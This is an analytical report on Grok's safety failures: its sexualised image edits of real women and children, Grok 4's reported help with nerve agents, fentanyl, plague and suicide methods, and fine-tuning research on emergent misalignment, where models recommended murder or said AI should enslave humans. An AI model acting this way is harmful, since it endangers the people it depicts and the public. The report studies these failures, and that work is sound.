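*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January the Grok account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards". On 8 January X limited image creation through the account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. A week later xAI announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear and other revealing clothes. It also promised to block such content in places where it is illegal.

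These changes applied unevenly across xAI's products. The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis. The *Times* found that the Grok account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still produce images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This looks like a rule against particular garments, which users can easily get around by asking for different ones.

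Nine months later, Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, told a council hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds. The company's representative, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, replied that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Menin presumably consented to a picture she made of herself, so it was not abuse. But Grok had no obvious way to identify the user, and it would probably have made such an image for a stranger with her photograph.

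In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies knowingly launched Grok without adequate safeguards and promoted its "spicy mode" to win users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms of service while "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. That may be true of some of the most explicit material, but it poorly describes early January, when users simply asked a public account for bikini pictures and got them. Musk gave a similar explanation for the July posts, putting much of the blame on users who manipulated Grok.

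### The engineer's testimony

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, also testified at Menin's hearing on 16 October 2026. He said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim, who had built systems used to train Grok, testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss told him that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang (2026) adds in *xAI Safety* that Kim described pressure from the company to bypass safety features.

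Kim is not a neutral witness, because he sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He claims that the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. At the hearing, Castillo Madrid said she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or allegations, so she neither confirmed nor disputed the staffing figure.

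He also left three months before the image surge, so he can't say first-hand what caused it. He was closer to the July posts, after which he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies, according to his complaint as quoted in the Ukrainian news report *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026).

If Kim's staffing figure is right, both of Grok's limits may have been weak because xAI neglected both. Three people out of 200 is 1.5% of the technical staff. A team that small could leave the hateful posts, the images and the weapons answers all poorly guarded, even if training Grok to be cruder had no effect on how likely it was to give dangerous help. The failure of both limits at one company therefore doesn't establish that one failure caused the other.

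### A forbidden category next to a permitted one

xAI never meant to permit sexual images of children, which its rules for users, its refusal policy and its input filter all ruled out. What xAI had loosened was adult sexual content, and the failure that followed included the forbidden category beside it.

The order of events doesn't prove that the loosening caused the failure. Spicy Mode had been available for about four months before the surge. In December, everyone became able to edit photographs, and Grok began posting the results publicly. A company that banned nudity altogether could still have trouble if it released a tool that edited photographs of strangers to show them in swimwear.

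There is still good reason to expect trouble here, even if nothing odd happens inside the model. Pfefferkorn's point about grey areas applies fully to images. Once a developer allows sexual images of consenting adults, the system must judge both age and consent very accurately. In CCDH's sample, about one sexualised image in 129 showed a child. If xAI had wanted to allow the other 128 and had added an age check that caught 95% of the images showing children, the check would still have let through more than 1,000 of them in eleven days, on CCDH's estimate.

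A filter that reads only the words of a request can't solve the problem either. A request to change someone's clothes may use the same words for a user's own holiday photograph, a colleague's profile picture and a picture of a child. The system has to examine the photograph to estimate the person's age, and even that doesn't show whether the person agreed.

The loosened category and the forbidden one are therefore more closely related than swearing and chemistry are. The images are strong evidence that relaxing one rule can make a closely related rule harder to maintain, but weak evidence that it makes a model more willing to help with weapons.

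### Speech, dangerous help or a third kind?

The division between offensive speech and hazardous assistance works well when the harm comes either from a reader's reaction to the words or from what the response enables the user to do. Several kinds of content don't fit neatly into either category.

Propaganda looks most like speech, because it works by persuading or frightening the people who see it. But AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that Grok's image tool had also produced illegal Nazi and Islamic State material. It seems better to treat propaganda as speech until it does a job for a violent organisation, and then as help. A request for an Islamic State recruitment poster, for example, could come from a teacher preparing a lesson on extremism or from a recruiter. A permissive developer that treated all propaganda as speech would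 make the poster for both, and would be doing a terrorist group's design work. A developer that treated it all as dangerous help would refuse both, and would struggle to explain why an aggressive party-political poster is any different. The July posts were vile, but they remain speech by this standard because they gave nobody finished material for a campaign or the means to carry one out.

Whether content is harassment depends on whom it targets. Indicator reports that Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. A rule that allows offensive symbols and adult sexual content would permit each element separately, so classifying the image as speech misses what is wrong with it. Classifying it as hazardous assistance is better, since Grok did work that the harasser might have lacked the skill to do. But that classification doesn't fit a stream of insults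 aimed at a schoolgirl, which would hurt her even though any bully could write them unaided.

Information about **self-harm** methods is plainly dangerous help. xAI's August 2025 refusal policy covered crimes that could seriously hurt *other* people, so its wording leaves out people at risk of harming themselves, although the Grok 4.1 filter does include self-harm. The hard case is someone who writes honestly about wanting to die but doesn't ask for a method. The message isn't offensive and doesn't seek dangerous help, and a curt refusal could make matters worse. The model needs to respond with care, which limits on offensive speech and hazardous assistance can't provide.

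Intimate images are the best argument for a third kind, which would be content that itself injures an identifiable person who has not agreed to it. A fake nude of a real woman wrongs her as soon as someone makes and shares it. By contrast, a weapon recipe harms nobody until someone acts on it, and a crude joke about nobody in particular has no victim.

That definition is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. It includes a rude cartoon of a president, who is identifiable and has not agreed to it, though most people would call the cartoon satire. New York's council is considering a bill against unauthorised AI depictions of elected officials, and a broad version could cover that cartoon. The definition also leaves out a sexual image of a wholly invented child, because the image has no identifiable victim. The company calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent "whether real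 or AI-generated", and it is right to forbid it. So the third kind needs at least a consent rule with some room for satire and a flat ban on sexual images of children.

A chatbot test made up only of vulgar jokes and weapons requests would have missed the January failure entirely, because a model could pass it and still generate images that undress strangers on request.

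## What dangerous help did Grok 4 give in July 2025, and what did xAI add?

For months before xAI released Grok 4, users had complained that Grok would help with weapons. In January 2025, some people on X said it would explain how to make explosives. xAI released Grok 3 the following month, and within days the complaints were much worse.

### The warnings about Grok 3

Linus Ekenstam, co-founder of the software company Flocurve, said Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons, with a list of suppliers. He said it had also drawn up plans to assassinate Musk. Other users reported getting help with hard drugs and 3D-printed guns. According to the Daily Dot (2025), Ekenstam and about nine other people tried to reach xAI to get the model fixed or switched off for a while.

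xAI then added some guardrails. Ekenstam said that they seemed to work at first but that it was "still possible to work around some of it", as VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* recounts. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, treated the episode as harm that had already happened. Its reason, in the OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), was that Grok had generated the instructions and a developer had shown them publicly. That is a low bar, because it counts the text as harm whether or not anyone could have used it.

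In the same week, users found an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking. For a short time, Grok 3 was restrictive about one kind of political speech and permissive about weapons, roughly the reverse of what xAI says it wants. This shows that the product can be strict on one limit while loose on the other, though a single line in a prompt is not evidence about training.

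xAI also published its draft safety framework that February. In it, xAI (2025) said that it intended to give Grok "adequate safeguards" before general release and to have internal and outside red teams attack them. The draft covered only models "not currently in development", so it is unclear whether it ever applied to Grok 4. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six, and by then Grok 4 was already public.

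### A launch without a safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card or any other published account of its safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes how this broke with the practice of other leading developers. xAI had not joined the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on their major new models. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and how it assessed their risks. It did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a report existed.

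Two safety researchers at rival companies objected publicly. One was Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Barak said that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". He added that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needed a jailbreak.

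Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He accepted that Google and OpenAI, which had both published safety reports late, had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and recorded the results.

Both men worked for competitors, and Barak said he had been reluctant to comment for that reason. Their main complaint, that xAI had not published a report, was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. These tests measure a model's abilities, such as its knowledge of virology, not whether it refuses to help. Even if Hendrycks was right, he had not answered Barak's question about whether anyone had trained Grok to refuse.

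### What Grok 4 answered

The most detailed account of Grok 4's answers came from an anonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The user, who goes by Eleventh Hour, tested the model on 10 and 11 July with plain requests, adding at most a flimsy pretext. Grok 4 reportedly gave detailed help with:

- making two nerve agents
- making the opioid fentanyl
- growing plague bacteria
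- methods of suicide
- writing Arabic propaganda that called for mass killing.

Grok 4 also answered a request about building a nuclear weapon, though the tester thought the answer had little practical use. Eleventh Hour did not test malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons, so the list is not a complete account of what Grok would do.

Most of these answers are clearly hazardous assistance. The propaganda is a borderline case, but it urged attacks on particular cities, and a recruiter could have used it as written.

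The tester, Eleventh Hour, was happy for AI models to write pornography or express politically incorrect opinions, and for xAI to market Grok as "unfiltered", but thought that help with nerve agents went far beyond any reasonable meaning of the word. xAI's written policy makes the same distinction, and the tester's complaint was that Grok didn't follow it.

### Recognising danger and answering anyway

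Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers and shows users a summary. In several of Eleventh Hour's tests, the summary described the request as dangerous or illegal, and Grok then researched the subject and answered in full. The tester found this pattern particularly alarming.

A model might answer a request it should refuse for two broad reasons. It may fail to recognise the request as harmful, in which case its developer needs to improve its judgement, for example by training it on disguised requests. Or it may recognise the harm but lack a strong tendency to refuse. Better judgement would not fix this second problem, because the model needs training or instructions to decline requests it already recognises as harmful. The summaries suggest that Grok 4 had the second problem.

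*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, divides such failures into narrower categories. In one pattern, the model argues that the request isn't really harmful. In another, it accepts that it should refuse, then overrides that conclusion. In a third, the model might treat the content as harmful but supply it with a warning, as though that made it acceptable.

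Grok's reported reasoning about nerve agents doesn't fit the first pattern, because Grok called the request dangerous. It doesn't clearly fit the second either, because Eleventh Hour doesn't describe Grok concluding that it should refuse. If xAI had done little refusal training, Grok may never have reached that conclusion and so had nothing to override.

The plague test is an exception because the visible reasoning had almost nothing to do with the request. Grok was searching X for xAI's announcements, so the reasoning is no evidence that it recognised the danger. In the suicide test, Grok interpreted an ambiguous request as being about suicide, then gave instructions when it should have offered support.

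*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) held a particular chain of reasoning fixed and found that the model's decision to refuse or comply then varied much less, which means that the written reasoning affects the decision. Grok's summaries of its reasoning are therefore worth taking seriously, although a summary can leave out a step that affected the decision.

A more direct test is to keep the same model and tell it to refuse. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), published on 14 July, reports results from more than 1,000 attack scenarios. Grok 4 scored 0.42 out of 100 for safety with no system prompt and 98.81 with a short, basic one. The weights were presumably the same each time, so the change came from the instructions.

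SplxAI, however, sells a tool for strengthening prompts, so it benefits commercially from showing a dramatic gap. Its test is also weak evidence about whether Grok 4 could recognise harmful requests, because the company wrote its prompt for a finance chatbot, and a chatbot that stuck to finance would refuse a question about explosives simply for being off topic. xAI's later finding is more useful. xAI reports that when it put its refusal policy in the system prompt, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. A model that could not recognise such requests would have improved much less when told to refuse them.

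All this makes missing refusal training a simpler explanation for the July failure than spillover. A model without proper refusal training would have answered these requests even if xAI had trained it to be polite. The failure also counts against xAI's claim that its models tend to refuse malicious requests without any safety-specific training, because any such tendency in Grok 4 was too weak to make it refuse a plain request for a nerve agent.

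### How much weight can one tester bear?

Eleventh Hour's evidence is thin. It comes from one anonymous person who had never posted on the forum before and who made only a handful of requests. The tester didn't try the same requests on another company's model, and no chemist or biologist checked the answers. Language models can write confident laboratory instructions that would fail, so Grok's answers may have been less dangerous than they looked, though even a non-expert can see that Grok didn't refuse.

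SplxAI compared Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o scored 18.04 for safety, which is poor but far better than Grok 4's 0.42.

HELM, a collection of standard tests run by Stanford researchers, offers a broader comparison. The table gives scores for five of the models in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). The maximum score is 1, and higher is safer.

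| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | HELM AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Grok 4 came last on all three, slightly behind DeepSeek R1, which fits Barak's remark. The HarmBench result is especially relevant because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains, HELM gives each model the 400 requests directly, without the original test's attack methods. A low score means that the model often gave unsafe answers to direct requests. But the requests cover misinformation and cybercrime as well as chemical and biological harm, so the 0.40 score doesn't measure help with weapons alone.

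Grok 4 did better in the middle column, scoring 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests. The benchmark consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and HELM runs it without a system prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*. A model with "no meaningful safety guardrails", as Eleventh Hour described Grok 4, should not score that high. Either the tester overstated the problem or xAI had improved the model's safeguards before Stanford tested it. Both are possible, because the Future of Life Institute retrieved the scores in November 2025, months after the first complaints.

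### The July filters

By 15 July, Eleventh Hour had noticed Grok blocking some requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. The filters looked rudimentary and seemed to react to particular words, and they did not stop any of the approaches in the original post. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day but saw no further changes at that point.

A word filter is quick to add, but it doesn't fix the problem the summaries exposed, because the model is no more likely to refuse the requests that get through. It may also block a student's question about the history of chemical warfare that contains filtered words.

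### The model card of 20 August

Six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it, in which the company admitted that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crime and were easy to hijack with planted instructions. xAI did not say whether this was also true of Grok 4 at launch.

The card's results confirm that safeguards were necessary. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the product, while human experts averaged 22.1%. In its February draft, xAI had given 15% as an example threshold for the same test. The August framework has no such capability thresholds and relies on safeguards to prevent misuse.

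xAI described two main additions. It placed the refusal policy in the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks. It also used filters, themselves AI models, to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

To test the result, xAI wrote requests that showed clear criminal intent and translated them, producing thousands of requests across six languages. Another AI model judged whether Grok had refused. The rate at which Grok 4 answered the plain requests was 0.00, both in xAI's web product and through its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model). With jailbreaks added, the rate was at most 0.01.

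These scores are excellent but less precise than they look. A rate of 0.00 is rounded and could be anything below 0.5%, so if there were 3,000 requests, Grok could have answered up to 14 of them. Every request appeared in six languages, so 3,000 requests would include only 500 different ones. xAI also did not report how often human graders agreed with the AI judge.

Grok 4 did much worse when it could act as well as talk, evidently because the refusal policy that worked in conversation did not fully carry over. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that require several steps and software tools, Grok 4 had an answer rate of 0.14, or about one task in seven, without any jailbreak.

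AI Lab Watch pointed out that the card also has no score for the internal biology and chemistry benchmark on which xAI had set its 1-in-20 ceiling. Readers could not tell whether Grok 4 met the only numerical standard for misuse that xAI published on the same day.

#### The missing baseline

The card has no table of answer rates without the refusal policy and filters, so the final score of 0.00 doesn't show how much Grok 4's refusals depend on them. If the model answered 60% of harmful requests without these safeguards, they would account for most of the refusals, and the underlying model would still be unsafe. If it answered only 2%, most of the refusals would come from post-training.

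For anyone looking for spillover, the most important gap in the card is the lack of refusal results without the added safeguards. xAI evidently could have tested this, because it removed the safeguards to measure Grok's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and published those results.

#### A nerve-agent answer after the card

The card reported near-zero rates, but about a week after xAI published it, Grok 4 still answered a plain request about making a nerve agent, according to AI Lab Watch. It stopped shortly afterwards. Some words now seemed to trigger a filter, and the model itself sometimes refused.

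One possible explanation is that xAI's test requests stated their criminal purpose and this one didn't. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* raises another possibility, that xAI had deliberately kept its filters narrow. That seems unlikely for nerve agents, because xAI's framework had listed the production of chemicals in the most tightly controlled class of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes nerve agents, among the steps it would restrict.

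Timing may explain more. AI Lab Watch later noted that xAI had apparently added the instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt in late August. If so, many users did not have the safeguards described in the card until days after it came out, and the model's behaviour changed when xAI added them.

Other companies were also starting to rely on safeguards around this time. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares four companies and finds that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind had published almost none. xAI had not explained what its filters were or how well they worked, and the card reported no red-teaming of them.

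xAI also changed the card without saying so. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside body that had tested Grok 4's hacking abilities. xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August but kept the claim about outside testing and the date of 20 August. There may be an innocent reason for this, but it left readers unable to ask the evaluator whether xAI had described the results fairly.

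### Is refusing a nerve-agent request just brand safety?

Some commenters on Eleventh Hour's post thought the findings hardly mattered. One argued that people were confusing brand safety, which protects a company from embarrassment, with existential risk, the danger that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. On this view, a system is dangerous because of what it can do. Any language model can produce hideous text before its developer trains it not to, and that training doesn't affect whether a far more capable successor would seize power.

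The same side of the debate suggested that refusals might make things slightly worse. Researchers hope to use AI models to supervise other AI models, and a model that keeps refusing to deal with unpleasant material would supervise badly. The commenter who made this point was unsure of it, because a model trained never to say anything ugly might instead be a more reliable supervisor. The commenter thought the effect was small either way.

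Opponents agreed that capability matters more than refusals, but they still thought a company was negligent about safety if its model readily explained how to make a nerve agent. The other side replied that skipping a precaution that does nothing isn't negligent.

xAI's own documents make that reply hard to sustain. In August, xAI presented Grok 4 as a model with strong biological and chemical knowledge that posed a low risk because of its safeguards. One commenter pointed out that if those safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic task it had set itself, and either did not realise this or was lying about it. xAI would have looked more credible, the same commenter conceded, if it had openly called such measures theatre. But it had said the opposite.

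The case for negligence can also be made without the August documents. In its February draft, xAI acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. That month, users publicly warned the company about Grok 3. xAI then released a more capable model that answered similar requests, with no published evidence that it had tested whether the model would refuse them.

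"Brand safety" fairly describes some limits on offensive speech, and perhaps much of the alarm about Grok's antisemitic posts, but it is a poor description of a refusal to help with a nerve agent. A chemical attack that killed a hundred people would not threaten humanity's survival, but the harm would go far beyond embarrassment for xAI. The commenters who dismissed the findings were right that the July failure is weak evidence about whether a future Grok might escape human control, but they were wrong to treat all chatbot refusals as the same sort of thing.

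Eleventh Hour largely accepted that Grok 4 posed no existential risk, and was more worried about self-harm. Someone planning a chemical attack would still need materials, equipment and skill after reading Grok's instructions, and the instructions might be wrong. A person in a suicidal crisis faces fewer obstacles, so even an easily bypassed filter could save a life by delaying them.

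## What happens when a model is trained to be crude or provocative?

Outsiders cannot retrain Grok, but researchers have retrained many other models on small sets of bad, rude or odd examples and recorded what else changed. Few of them used crude speech, and those who did mostly did not measure whether the model complied with harmful requests more often. Each experiment therefore provides only part of the evidence for or against spillover from crude speech to harmful compliance.

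### Insecure code and eight harmless questions

Much of this research follows from a surprising result about computer code. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without warning the user. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

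The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what to do about boredom or a tiresome husband. Another AI model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time, which was the first clear case of emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned version suggested having the husband killed, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero with weaker models.

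Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models: one on secure code, one on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and one on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of them showed similar misalignment on the eight questions. The researchers argue that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers, because secretly adding a security hole to someone's program looks malicious, while supplying one on request does not.

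If the same is true of speech, it matters how a developer teaches a model to be rude. Training examples in which a user asks for a filthy limerick and gets one should be fairly safe. Examples in which a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets abuse would be riskier, because they show an assistant being hostile to the person it is supposed to help. The *Nature* study did not test this on speech.

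Another of their training sets is a little closer to offensive speech. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences, many containing numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. Such numbers are at worst tasteless, yet the model still gave misaligned answers, most often when questions were formatted like the training examples. But the sequences were generated by a model instructed to be evil, so the offensive associations may not be the only cause of the misalignment.

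### Behaving badly is different from complying

The comparison with the compliance-trained models is the most important part of the study for Grok. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests but behaved badly elsewhere. The compliance-trained models answered harmful requests without becoming broadly malicious.

A model's score on the eight questions is therefore poor evidence about hazardous assistance. A model that praises Nazis when asked about a dinner party may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and one that answers the questions pleasantly may explain it. Grok 4's reported behaviour in July 2025 looks more like that of the compliance-trained models, because the complaint was that it gave dangerous help when asked, not that it recommended poison to people who had asked about something else.

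The "MechaHitler" posts look more like emergent misalignment. An anonymous referee makes that comparison in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, suggesting that the effect "may now have occurred 'in the wild'". The resemblance is loose, however, because emergent misalignment comes from a change to a model's weights, and xAI blamed the posts on a change to the prompt.

Another referee doubted that there was much to explain, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Narrow training might therefore simply teach a model to stop refusing, on other subjects too. The researchers replied that training a model to comply leaves it open to misuse but doesn't make it malicious. Their reply is convincing on the main point, since lost refusals would explain why a model answers a request for a murder plan, but not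 why it recommends murder to someone who only complained about a husband.

The referee's objection is still useful, because other training sets damage refusals and behaviour together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights on each of 13 training sets, mostly wrong advice on subjects such as health, finance and law. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with about 400 test items for each. Three of these are close to the two limits: abusive speech, dangerous content (such as help with fraud, malware or violence) and CBRN risk.

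For each behaviour, they report how much of the possible worsening actually happened:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model gave dangerous answers to 20% of requests before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift over the training sets for five of the eight models.

| Model | Abusive speech | Dangerous content | CBRN risk |
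|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.000 |

The models that became much more abusive also gave much more dangerous content, so the separation in the *Nature* study is only a tendency. The training data probably explains some of the difference. When these eight models were trained on insecure code alone, their rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions was zero to two decimal places, so most of the harmful behavior came from training on other datasets.

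Training on bad advice could have caused both the abusive speech and the dangerous help, so this doesn't show that the first leads to the second. Ministral, which changed most, also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect that it performed worse overall.

The small CBRN shifts are encouraging because they suggest that training is less likely to accidentally make a model help with weapons of mass destruction than to make it abusive. But 307 of the 400 CBRN items are exam-style questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and only 93 are adversarial requests for weapons information. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge would do little harm on either type, however willing it was. The result is therefore only a rough guide to how a model that knows as much virology as Grok 4 would behave.

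### Teaching a model to swear

The closest thing to a test of edginess is a 2025 amateur experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. The experimenter had noticed that several commercial models would not swear unless directly asked, even when told to imitate a drill sergeant. Swearing was therefore a behavior that developers had trained models to avoid but that most people don't consider evil.

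In the experiment, one model wrote short factual answers about topics taken from Wikipedia titles. A second model rewrote them with frequent swearing and was told to keep the facts and helpfulness intact. Two AI reviewers rejected any rewrite that added hostility to the reader, slurs against a people or place, or invented facts. About 2,000 answers passed both reviews. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on those answers, trained a control on the original polite ones, and asked both models the eight questions.

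The automatic grader gave the swearing model very low scores, many of them undeserved. One profane but informative answer about a seed vault in Svalbard scored 10 out of 100. The experimenter switched to another grader and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. Anyone who uses an AI grader to compare a crude model with a polite one could mistake rudeness for dangerous behavior.

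The experimenter read the 75 worst-rated answers, and relatives spot-checked ten of those judgements. The write-up's count appears to be 10 clearly malicious answers, plus two that were merely selfish. The control produced no malicious answers. The model's overall rate of malice must have been lower than 10 in 75, because these were the worst answers from a larger set, unless the grader missed many malicious ones.

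Most of the other answers were what one might expect from a person who swears a lot. The model told a bored user to be more specific and stop whining. It said that as ruler of the world it would want a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels. But a few answers were sinister, including one in which it wished for a user to track down a woman who had left it, whatever that took. The experimenter thought even the harmful answers sounded like an unpleasant person rather than the cartoon villain that training on insecure code tends to produce.

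This is modest evidence that training a model to be crude can make it somewhat nastier as well as coarser. The model was small and, by the experimenter's account, less coherent after training. The control also learned from all the polite answers, including those whose rewrites had failed review, so the two training sets did not match exactly.

The experiment did not measure whether the swearing model complied more with dangerous requests. All eight questions are harmless, and the comparison in *Nature* shows why the answers to them can't replace a test of refusals. A follow-up would need only the two existing models and a list of harmful requests.

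### Excrement and bad taste

Crude subject matter seems to have a similar effect, even without swearing. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 correct but scatological answers. For example, the assistant in the data says "dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. Anthropic's Claude wrote the answers, and a separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them.

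Bostock then put the same eight questions to the model 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare but more common than in the original model, and they weren't only about excrement. One expressed a desire to hack into government systems, and another encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can make 1% to 2% of a model's answers on these tests misaligned. He suggested a control, and Bostock trained a model on the same questions with ordinary answers. That model gave fewer harmful answers than the scatological one.

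Bostock pointed out a remaining problem. At the start of training, the scatological answers were about twice as unexpected for the model as the ordinary ones, so the model had to change more to learn them. The harm might come from the size of that change and have little to do with the scatological content. Another forum user tested this by rewriting the answers in mystical language about universal awareness, which was even more unexpected for the model. The model trained on these answers became less misaligned than the scatological one, so oddness alone probably doesn't explain the result, though the comparison rests on one run of each.

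Anders Woodruff, whose work Bostock cites, got a larger effect from even milder training data. Woodruff fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-4.1 on answers to open questions about its preferences, in which it expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and the like. The tastes were harmless, such as a liking for accordion remixes, yet the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. Popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, had a much weaker effect.

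Several commenters on Bostock's post favoured the explanation that training teaches a model what sort of speaker it is supposed to be. A speaker who brings up excrement unprompted, or who enjoys things most people dislike, is slightly more likely than average to flout other norms, and the model adopts the other traits such a speaker would be likely to have. On this account, a developer who makes a model provocative can't assume that everything else about it will stay the same. Researchers have more direct evidence about how such a character might exist inside a model.

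The account complicates Grok's case because norms about crude speech differ. Some people who tell filthy jokes are kind and careful, and a model trained on examples of both their jokes and their kindness might learn that combination. A set of 200 answers about excrement doesn't show whether the speaker is kind or careful, so training on it leaves those traits unspecified.

These results also bear on how developers screen training data. Two AI reviewers passed the profane answers, and Claude passed the scatological ones, yet training on either set made a model somewhat more harmful. The reviewers were probably right about each answer individually. The harm came from what the whole set implied about the assistant, which checking answers one at a time will miss.

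Like the profanity experiment, neither of these experiments tested the model on dangerous requests. Domingues and colleagues have since added both training sets to their collection of 49, alongside tests for dangerous content and CBRN risk. But they left both out of their main run, which required at least 4,000 examples per set. That minimum excludes Bostock's set of 200 but not Woodruff's set of about 5,000. Everything needed for a direct test is therefore public.

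### Polite training weakens refusals too

If a model complies with more harmful requests after being trained to be crude, a control is needed before attributing the increase to crudeness, because training on polite text often has the same effect.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines seven chat models fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. Three of the datasets consisted of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

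| Training set | Runs in which refusal weakened | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Training on data for narrower tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly changed harmful compliance by no more than a few points. A plausible reason for the difference is that general instruction data shows an assistant that never refuses a request, across a wide range of subjects.

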